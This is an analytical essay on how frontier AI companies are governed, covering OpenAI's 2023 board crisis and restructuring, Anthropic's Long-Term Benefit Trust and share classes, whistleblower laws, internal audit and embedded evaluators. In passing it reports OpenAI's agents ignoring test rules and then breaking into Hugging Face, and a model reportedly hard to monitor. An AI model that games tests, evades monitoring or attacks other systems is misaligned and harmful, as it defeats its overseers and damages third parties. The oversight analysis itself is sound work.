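Anthropic is the obvious test. Its founders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, had helped build OpenAI's early language models. They left over disagreements by the end of 2020 and started a company that was supposed to do the same work more carefully. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that they founded it because AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions, "but we aren't confident it will go well".

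Safety was probably not their only reason for leaving. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach* describes a long dispute between Dario Amodei and Greg Brockman that grew into a fight over control of the language models. Amodei also felt that OpenAI had denied him recognition and kept him out of important meetings, including one with Barack Obama. The plan may still be a good one, but these mixed motives are a reason to judge it by its results.

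The best evidence that Anthropic raised standards is that other companies adopted similar practices. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety frameworks that resemble Anthropic's. *Two Anthropics* warns that the companies may have developed these independently, since large AI companies face similar pressure from regulators. More recently, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and by Amodei's account the White House Accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry less than three weeks later. The timing fits his "Race to the Top", but the attack on Hugging Face had already given everyone a reason to want outside inspectors. Amodei's story about recruits who tell other companies why they chose Anthropic would be stronger evidence if one of those companies confirmed it.

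Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge could also lower standards elsewhere, if rivals take it as permission to weaken their own. *Two Anthropics* adds that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it becomes a serious competitor for their revenue and contracts. Amodei believes the opposite, that a company in the lead has more power to raise other companies' standards. Both effects could occur, since a rival may copy a practice that attracts recruits and ignore one that would slow down its products.

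There is much less doubt that Anthropic added a competitor. In a 2023 discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to be near the front but not at the very front, to avoid making the race worse. This account is second-hand, and the aim may never have been official policy. But by November 2026 Amodei was writing about the company's "commercial lead", which he admits speeds up the field. In Gan's model, going from two companies to three shortens the dangerous period from about 28 months to 18 and raises the probability of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. The model treats all companies as equally careful, so these figures include the harm from an extra competitor but not any benefit from that competitor being more careful.

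*Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should judge Anthropic by its original justification, and that the company has moved from cautious demonstrations towards selling models to Amazon and the military. That is a fair standard, but failing it wouldn't show that the world would have been better off without Anthropic. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, OpenAI might have faced less competition and kept some of its most safety-minded researchers, who could have objected from inside when it disbanded the superalignment team. But OpenAI might also have overruled them, as Leike says it overruled him, and he couldn't then have left for Anthropic.

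## Company structures meant to hold leaders to their promises

When Leike objected to OpenAI's priorities from inside the company, its leaders could overrule him. But OpenAI and Anthropic have each given somebody the legal power to overrule their leaders, because they expected profit and safety to conflict one day. OpenAI's board used that power against Altman in November 2023 but had to back down within five days.

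### OpenAI's promise to step aside

Altman, Brockman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. It had no shareholders, and its directors chose their own successors, so no investor could vote them out. Donations were too small for the board's plans, so in 2019 the board moved the business into a for-profit subsidiary to let Microsoft invest $1 billion. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) explains that the nonprofit's directors kept control of the subsidiary. OpenAI told investors in writing to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", because the mission came before profit.

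OpenAI also capped investors' returns at up to 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. OpenAI explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the cap was meant to give it less reason to chase unlimited value and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". Limiting returns does give a company less reason to hurry, but under the highest cap, an investor who put in $1 billion could still take out $100 billion, which leaves a strong incentive to hurry.

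OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, the company would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

If OpenAI's rivals had believed this promise, it could have eased the race, because a company that plans to join the leader gains little by cutting corners to beat it. But OpenAI would decide for itself which projects were careful enough, how close they were to AGI and who was ahead.

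The trigger also comes late. If a rival's chance of success is the same every year, it must exceed 29% for success within two years to be more likely than not. In the invented example about reputation, breaking a promise becomes advantageous once the yearly chance of AGI reaches about 23%, or only 41% over two years. So a company could have good reason to abandon the promise before the trigger is met.

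OpenAI's new principles, published in April 2026, no longer include its promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI and to assist it instead, Euronews (2026) reported. Altman had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution was to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. He has a point, because merging the two leading projects would concentrate power in the way Kokotajlo fears. But the timing is awkward, because Anthropic had forecast in early 2025 that AGI would arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anyone at OpenAI who believed that forecast and thought Anthropic was careful had reason to ask whether the promise already applied.

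### Five days in November 2023

The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. It said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the directors, but gave no examples.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said in a 2024 podcast that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. Gioino (2026) notes in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that former directors testified in Musk's case that Altman had misled them. Sutskever had made the same charge in his memo. Altman denied under oath that he had tried to deceive the board.

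The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". That finding is narrow, since a board may remove a chief executive it no longer believes even when it is not obliged to. The directors who oversaw the review had also joined under the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI did not publish the full report. The review is therefore weak evidence that Altman had been candid, though it is better evidence that the dispute was about candour.

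Over the weekend Microsoft promised jobs to all of OpenAI's employees. By Monday most of them had signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the directors resigned and Altman returned.

OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake when the board dismissed Altman. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, describes a deal that let them sell shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital. After the dismissal, outside investors began to pull out of such deals and considered valuing the company's shares at zero. When the Thrive deal closed in February 2024, it valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

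The letter is therefore weak evidence of whether Altman had been honest. Most of the signatories had not seen the board's evidence, and they stood to lose a lot of money if the board won. Some had other motives too. Sutskever signed to save a company he had helped build, and others probably admired Altman or didn't want to be the only person on their team who refused.

Microsoft held 49% of the for-profit subsidiary and supplied its computing power. Altman had told an interviewer that if Microsoft cut OpenAI off from its servers, the company's work would be "effectively paralyzed". The directors could legally choose a chief executive, but they could not make 700 people come to work or force Microsoft to keep the servers running.

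According to the staff letter, the board had told OpenAI's executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That was correct in principle, since a charity for safe AGI might prefer no OpenAI to a reckless one, but the researchers would have rebuilt OpenAI inside Microsoft, where no board had that mission. Sutskever also testified that the directors heard a proposal that weekend for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The merger did not happen. Altman returned, and all but one of the directors left.

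### The brief and the 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, leaving the nonprofit with a large stake but no control. Twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo, opposed this in their April 2025 brief in Musk's lawsuit. They wrote that OpenAI's leaders had told staff the nonprofit's control was essential and had used it to recruit people. They also warned that a company free of that control would have little incentive to keep the charter's promise to assist a rival.

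OpenAI answered that the nonprofit would remain, and that Anthropic, where some of the twelve former employees now worked, was also a public benefit corporation. This answer was incomplete, because Anthropic also has a trust that elects most of its directors. The twelve are good sources on what OpenAI told its staff, since they were there. Their prediction about the rival clause was also fairly accurate, although OpenAI dropped the clause while the nonprofit still had control.

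In May 2025, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in charge. It had held talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, and it needed them not to object. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, on conditions that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set out in a public statement.

| | 2019 structure | Since October 2025 |
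|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary | The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove every director of the company |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Ordinary shares with no cap |
| Mission and profit | The mission came first | Directors weigh both, but may consider only the mission on safety and security |
| Stopping a release | A matter for the board | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order it |
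| Changing the rules | No special duty to warn the states | OpenAI must tell the attorney general before significant changes |

The rule on safety is much stricter than the law on public benefit corporations, which only requires directors to balance several interests. The committee can also halt a release, although the use of AI that worries Kokotajlo most happens before any release.

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board and that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. This overlap weakens these powers, because a director who approves a risky launch for the company would have to object to it for the Foundation. The states required the committee's chair to stay off the company's board and a second Foundation director to do so within a year, but the other directors can still outvote those two.

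Critics have paid more attention to the removal of the word "safely" from OpenAI's mission, which used to be to build AI that "safely" benefits humanity. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, ties the removal to the restructuring, while Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that the word was already missing from the wording for 2024. Fried seems right that the deletion matters little as long as the Foundation keeps its veto on safety. He worries more that OpenAI will ask the attorneys general to loosen the terms if they make it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

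### Musk's failed lawsuit

Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. He wanted the court to remove both men, dismantle the for-profit company, and direct up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, as Ruwitch (2026) reported.

After a three-week trial, a nine-person jury took two hours on 18 May 2026 to decide that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed his claims. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* notes that the case ended before the jurors could consider whether OpenAI's founders had broken their promises.

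The testimony is therefore more useful than the verdict for judging OpenAI's candour. But it came from people who had a quarrel or stood to gain or lose a fortune, and Musk owned a competing AI company.

Employees and the public could not have brought the case. *Amoral Drift* explains that usually only a nonprofit's own directors and the state attorney general can sue its directors for neglecting their duties. A donor sued too late, so enforcing OpenAI's mission now depends largely on two state officials. They may soon have more to do, because OpenAI was worth $852 billion and preparing its own share offering when it won the case, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

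### Who elects Anthropic's board

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from early on. In 2023 it added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company. They hold a special class of shares, Class T, whose main power is to elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how that power was to grow, from electing one of five directors at first to two and then three, a majority.

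The Trust now fills four of the board's seven seats, but it has been slow to do so. In October, loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the four had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Under the company's certificate of incorporation at the time, the chief executive broke ties. So for at least five months the Trust's appointees were not a majority, and Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote if the two groups had disagreed.

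The Trust doesn't manage the company. Anthropic must notify the trustees before taking some major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else, but trustees who objected would have to persuade their directors to stop the action.

It is also unclear who would correct the trustees if they did too little. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Anthropic's legal advisers say the company and large, long-standing groups of its shareholders can sue them. *Amoral Drift* observes that shareholders might sue a trustee who harmed the company, but presumably wouldn't sue one who allowed something profitable and unsafe.

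A large enough majority of shareholders can also dismiss the trustees altogether. Anthropic calls this provision a "failsafe", while Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch". Its full details are not public because Anthropic has not published the trust agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier post on LessWrong, warned that such an agreement could easily leave the trustees without real power, even if its drafters did not intend that. Publishing the agreement would settle whether the trustees have real power, and a company that asks outsiders to rely on its structure has little excuse for keeping the central document private.

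### What the share offering changed

Anthropic rearranged its shares when it went public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed for investors, calls the structure "novel". There are five classes of share. The table follows that filing and Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can decide |
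|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust | Elects four of the seven directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the other three directors |
| A | The public, as well as the founders | The remaining 49.9% |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

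If a majority of the founders can't agree, their share of the votes is split in the same proportions as the public's. The founders lose that share once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

Anthropic's founders now hold a majority of the ordinary votes, which protects the company well against impatient shareholders. Gioino's headline in June said that Wall Street could veto the company's safety mission, but if the failsafe survives and counts the founders' share, outside investors can't reach a supermajority without them.

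The founders gained the most from the change. Before the offering, investors with preferred shares chose one director and ordinary shareholders chose two, but the founders can now choose all three.

They also gained a way to resist the Trust. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, relaying a TechCrunch report, one of the Trust's four seats is "designated". If the board's nominating committee rejects the Trust's choice for that seat, or if the Trust removes the designated director without alleging misconduct, the committee can send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The Trust and the founders have three other seats each, so the designated director can decide a vote that splits between them. Mowshowitz (2026) therefore concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

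The employee vote gives a formal role to staff, the group that defeated the board at OpenAI. There are good arguments for it. Anthropic's staff know the company, a higher share of them signed Pacing the Frontier than at OpenAI or Google, and a vote over one seat is a far less destructive way to settle a dispute than 700 people threatening to resign. But they own shares in a company worth more than a trillion dollars. In a dispute over a costly delay, they would be voting on their own wealth, and most would probably side with the founders they chose to work for.

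Four of the five trustee seats were filled at the time of the filing. Neil Shah, the chair, runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October, shortly before an offering. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the offering to put more pressure on the structure. Mowshowitz thinks the trustees look like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. They are independent enough to stand up to a chief executive, but none is known for work on alignment, so they would have to rely on others to tell them when they should.

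Anthropic was fairly candid with its new investors about the danger. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned them its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz complains that the warning was brief and that the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement and that it would not limit the pace of frontier development on its own. Five weeks later, it chose on its own to delay a model by six weeks, so in that respect it did slightly better than it had told shareholders to expect.

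Some of those shareholders have influence that doesn't depend on votes. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of stock in the offering, and that Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion. Microsoft showed in 2023 how much a supplier can do in a crisis without a board seat.

### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

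Google DeepMind has no comparable structure. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders got Google to promise an ethics board and, by their account, a ban on military uses of their technology. They then spent years negotiating for more legal independence, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting it. No trustee or outside director could hold Google to what the founders had wanted. Google dropped its public pledge against AI weapons in 2025, and a Pentagon contract led Turner to resign the next year.

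Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control a majority of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. They can ignore outside shareholders much as Anthropic's founders can, but a trust does not choose most of Alphabet's directors, and no attorney general has set safety conditions for the company.

DeepMind does have one advantage, which is that Alphabet earns enough from advertising to pay for much of its AI research and so has less need to please new investors. The law doesn't force Alphabet to race either. Courts give directors of ordinary American companies wide freedom to make careful decisions that cost money, which is why some scholars quoted in *Amoral Drift* consider public benefit corporations almost redundant. Alphabet's directors could slow DeepMind down at any time, but outsiders have no reason to expect this beyond the directors' good sense.

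### Whether profit wears the structures down

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the way companies lose their social aims. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a clean company, planning to make it dirty and more profitable. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision won't change the result, so even those who would rather keep the company clean sell their shares. The directors expect this, so they make the company dirty themselves to keep their jobs.

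*Amoral Drift* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people. They limited shareholders' control but paid staff and suppliers in shares, creating "superstakeholders" who want profit as much as any investor and can also stop the company from working. The November 2023 crisis fits this argument well, though the chapter acknowledges that its account of motives is speculative. Anthropic's offering also fits, because the company strengthened its defences against public investors while its suppliers bought more stock and its employees gained a vote.

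One remedy would be to give staff more shares if the company avoids AI accidents and fewer if it doesn't. The chapter sees two difficulties:

- Somebody has to measure safety, and a board that has itself drifted can't be trusted to do it. An outside body like Anthropic's Trust might.
- Such awards usually pay out after three years, which won't influence a researcher whose work becomes dangerous decades later.

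If Kokotajlo's forecasts are right, the second difficulty mostly disappears, because three years would cover the period that matters. The first would remain, and Anthropic's trustees would need far more technical help than four part-time experts from other fields can provide.

Fried and Reiter worry about the opposite failure, in which the guardians do too much. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 they announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the company's licence in Israel. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, and the next year it gave the Israeli licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream there. The directors had hurt the investors and brought about the reverse of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's board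 did the same, because Altman stayed while most of the directors and, eventually, the most safety-minded researchers left.

The comparison is less convincing for OpenAI. If WilmerHale was right, the board acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because it thought his products unsafe, so it was hardly pursuing its mission too zealously. It is also hard to know what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI three years before the crisis, and Leike blamed his own exit on a long dispute over priorities. The directors made a serious mistake when they dismissed a popular chief executive without telling his staff why. A board that had better evidence, or was more willing to share it, might have won.

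The evidence from Europe, where foundations control many companies, is more hopeful. Research cited in *Amoral Drift* finds that these companies do fairly well financially and that the arrangement can help preserve their purpose. Fried and Reiter reply that at firms such as Novo Nordisk, the Danish drugmaker, the foundation and the investors want much the same thing. A drug company seldom has to choose between its mission and its main product, whereas an AI company might have to stop building its main product.

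Fried and Reiter still prefer Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's, because trustees who can lose their jobs won't go too far. They concede that this also makes the trustees more likely to do too little, which is the greater danger if the employees who left are right. They also say that guardians at one or two companies won't help society much if rivals without guardians rush to take the business the careful companies give up. Fried told Gioino that somebody might copy Anthropic's structure if it works for 10 or 15 years, but Amodei doesn't expect to have nearly that long.

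## Warning channels and outside inspection

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's Foundation can overrule a chief executive only if they learn in time that something is wrong. They could hear this from employees who feel safe speaking up, or from inspectors working inside the company. Either would help even if the leaders were dishonest, as long as the leaders could not silence the employees or send the inspectors away.

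### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprints it in full. Platformer counted eleven signatories from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo, Saunders and Hilton signed by name, but the four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

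They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have little duty to tell anyone. That leaves employees among the few people who could hold the companies to account, yet confidentiality agreements let them complain only to the company itself. The signatories asked companies to accept four principles:

1. A company won't forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money the critic has already earned.
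2. It will set up an anonymous way to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. It will let staff raise concerns in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It won't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories aimed the first principle at agreements like the one OpenAI had just promised to stop using. The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, because it lets the employee decide when the other channels have failed. A company could reasonably object that product teams will stop inviting safety researchers to meetings if those researchers might publish what they hear. The signatories partly met this objection by agreeing that staff should try the anonymous channel first, once a good one exists.

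Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that, besides its anonymous hotline, OpenAI pointed to a Safety and Security Committee it had formed only the week before, led by members of its board. The hotline and the committee could meet part of the second principle by getting a concern to the directors, but neither provided a way to get it to a regulator or an independent expert.

An internal channel is of little use if executives hear a warning and overrule it, which may have happened before the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent to Altman in October 2026. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had told executives months before the attack that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives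 reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

In its account of the incident, OpenAI described warnings that the right people hadn't understood. If the Times is right, executives understood at least this one and chose speed, so they failed to show restraint. The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI had left these warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter from Casar. If it did, that is evidence that the company wasn't candid.

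### What the law protects

The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". The Hugging Face incident illustrates this gap. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote in a letter to OpenAI dated 9 September that breaking into other firms "could be considered a federal crime", so an employee who reported the break-in would have had a fair claim to protection. A warning would have done the most good in May, when OpenAI's agents were only ignoring the rules of a test, but it is much less clear that OpenAI broke any law then.

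After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of academics how California should regulate frontier AI. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended protecting whistleblowers and outside evaluators, because both can reveal more than companies choose to publish. Newsom signed SB 53 into law in September 2025. The table compares it with the EU's rules and a bill in the US Congress.

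| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Protects whistleblowers since August 2026 | A bill, introduced in May 2025 |
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and former staff | Current and former employees, and contractors |
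| For reporting what | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | A breach of the Act | A failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger, a security weakness, or a breach of federal law |
| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | The company or public authorities, and the public in limited cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or a manager |

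SB 53 addresses the complaint about unregulated risks because it lets an employee report a danger that breaks no law. The danger must be a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee who reports that OpenAI broke its own framework is reporting a breach of state law. But the company still writes most of the framework, and can revise it if it publishes the revision and its reasons.

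Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel. The company has to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and tell its directors about the reports every quarter. These requirements make part of the second principle compulsory in California.

The weakest part of SB 53 is its list of protected people. A safety researcher probably qualifies, but Coxon, whose job was to make models more capable, might not have. Recruiters and lawyers who see something alarming might not either, although they could still use California's ordinary whistleblower law if they thought the company had broken a law.

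The EU protects many more people, because the AI Act relies on a general whistleblower directive from 2019. Whistleblowers can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. However, they have to be reporting a breach of the Act, which exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. Someone worried about a model that a company uses only for its own research may have no breach to report. An employee in San Francisco could send a tip to Brussels, but might struggle to enforce European protection against an American employer.

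The US bill, led by Senator Chuck Grassley, would fill several of these gaps. It covers former employees, applies even if no one has broken the law, and would stop companies from using contracts to take the protection away. It does not appear to have passed either chamber by early December 2026. If it doesn't pass before the present Congress ends in early January, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

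None of these laws protects an employee for reporting a forecast. Under the US bill, at least, Saunders could have reported security holes that would have let hundreds of engineers steal GPT-4. But Kokotajlo's loss of confidence in how OpenAI would behave around AGI isn't a specific danger or a breach of anything. Leike's complaint about computing power would qualify in California only if OpenAI had specified an amount in its framework.

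### Auditors, reviewers and models nobody outside can see

Employees have to find a problem and then take a risk to report it. Other industries also pay people to look for problems. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), the governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposes a team inside the company that reports to its board instead of its chief executive.

He borrows the idea from a scheme that is common in banking. The people who build and sell a product are the first line and carry the main responsibility for its risks. Risk and compliance staff, the second line, advise and challenge them. Internal audit is the third, and checks whether the other two are doing their jobs. At an AI company, it could work like this:

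1. The auditors choose something to check, such as whether the company is following its safety framework.
2. They sit in on meetings, interview staff and read documents, looking for people who have ticked the boxes without doing the work.
3. They tell the directors how far to trust what managers have reported.
4. Employees can also bring them concerns in confidence, and the auditors take these to the board.

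The third step matters because non-executive directors work part-time and depend on managers for information. Schuett points to the OpenAI board's belief that Altman had withheld information from it, though he admits that nobody can tell whether auditors would have changed what happened in 2023. The fourth can be safer than going to a newspaper, because a warning about how to misuse a model can be dangerous to publish, while an internal auditor can pass it on within the company.

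Internal audit mainly addresses doubts about whether executives are candid with their own board. It also helps a little with doubts about ability, since auditors may notice that a dangerous-capability test doesn't measure what the company thinks it does. It does less for doubts about restraint, because the board still has to act on what the auditors report.

Schuett names three weaknesses:

- Audits cause friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors might have found flaws that added weeks or months.
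- Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are supposed to be independent of them.
- Few people know both auditing and AI.

Auditors also can't be more independent than the board they report to, which would limit their independence at OpenAI because its two boards overlap so much.

Schuett therefore wants outside firms to review companies as well. In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether a company followed its safety framework. For OpenAI's Astra model, a reviewer could have established when staff first suspected that it had reached the Critical level, what training continued afterwards, and whether the safeguards OpenAI specified were in place by then. OpenAI has answered some of these questions, but outsiders have had to take its word for the answers.

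A review like this tests whether a company restrains itself as well as whether it is candid, because the most revealing rules in a framework are the ones that require the company to give something up. However, a company can pass by removing a rule. Anthropic would have passed a review of its pause commitment in March 2026 because it had removed the commitment in February. Reviewers should therefore report on how the rules have changed and whether they are adequate, as Schuett also recommends. The company also usually chooses and pays its reviewer, and it has to show the reviewer secrets that a competitor would want.

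Models that a company keeps for its own use are harder to oversee. Stix and colleagues proposed extending safety frameworks to cover them, with rules on which staff and AI systems may use a model and for what. They also proposed that companies set up dedicated internal oversight bodies and share selected information with governments. SB 53 takes a small step in this direction by requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

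But the company itself decides how hard to look, makes the assessment and writes the summary. Three months is also a long time, given that OpenAI's agents went from breaking test rules to attacking Hugging Face in less than two.

### Evaluators inside the building

An evaluator who works inside the company doesn't have to wait for a quarterly summary. The METR and Redwood review of the Hugging Face incident showed what a short visit on the company's terms could miss, and Blumenthal's letter cited reports that OpenAI might have limited the review. That autumn, both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to longer arrangements. The table is based on Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

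| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who comes in | Six people from METR, and other evaluators on lesser terms | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access and scope | Close to an employee's for METR, less for the others | Each works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports; the others have more limited rights | They publish independently, but OpenAI can ask them to delay |

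On these terms, METR has a stronger position at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Someone with an employee's access can follow a worrying message to the next one and ask whoever wrote it what they meant. An agreed scope can stop that search at the most interesting point, as it did when the summer review left out the agents' misconduct in May. OpenAI's power to redact also looks wider, because a company can call almost any unpublished fact confidential. But OpenAI's arrangement involves four organisations with different methods, which are less likely to all miss the same problem.

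Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits their daily access but overstates their authority. A bank examiner works for the government, can demand documents by law, and can't be removed by the bank, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to have it. Even bank examiners can become too sympathetic to the people they see every day, which is one reason regulators rotate them.

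Embedded evaluators mainly address doubts about companies' candour. They could settle some years-long arguments, such as the one over how much computing power OpenAI gave its superalignment team. An evaluator with access to the allocation records could have reported the figure within a week. Evaluators could also check whether a company had cut the share of its computing power used for AI research to 10%, as Kokotajlo wants.

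Embedded evaluators can also catch some mistakes, but they don't solve alignment, and neither set of terms lets them stop a training run. If a company lacks restraint, the evaluators can only tell the public about it, after any redactions and delays.

### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

A dispute at OpenAI soon tested all these protections. On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face review, Mikita Balesni had worked with him on OpenAI's own investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

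OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". After they replied in public, it said a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required "a high degree of trust".

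On 8 October, the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They denied any foul play in their dealings with METR and denied having told The Information, a news site, about concerns that Astra was hard to monitor. Each also gave a personal account on X.

| | The reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR; OpenAI told him this aloud but not in writing | "Talking to METR was my job" |
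| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it, but it hadn't |
| Balesni | – | He took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and thinks OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests |

Constantin writes that, according to reports later that month, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. OpenAI itself had let Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher, see a great deal of internal material for the Hugging Face review. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information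 with anyone outside the company.

Many people use disappearing messages out of habit, but they can also use them to hide a leak, so the practice doesn't establish whether the researchers leaked anything. Because the messages are gone, OpenAI and the researchers may both be unable to show what was in them, even if it was harmless.

OpenAI had reason to worry about security. Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. The arrest isn't evidence against these three, but it makes it more plausible that the company was enforcing its rules strictly that month. But OpenAI gave Korbak and Wang quite different reasons. An investigation into one thing may have turned up another, or OpenAI may have wanted all three gone and looked for grounds afterwards.

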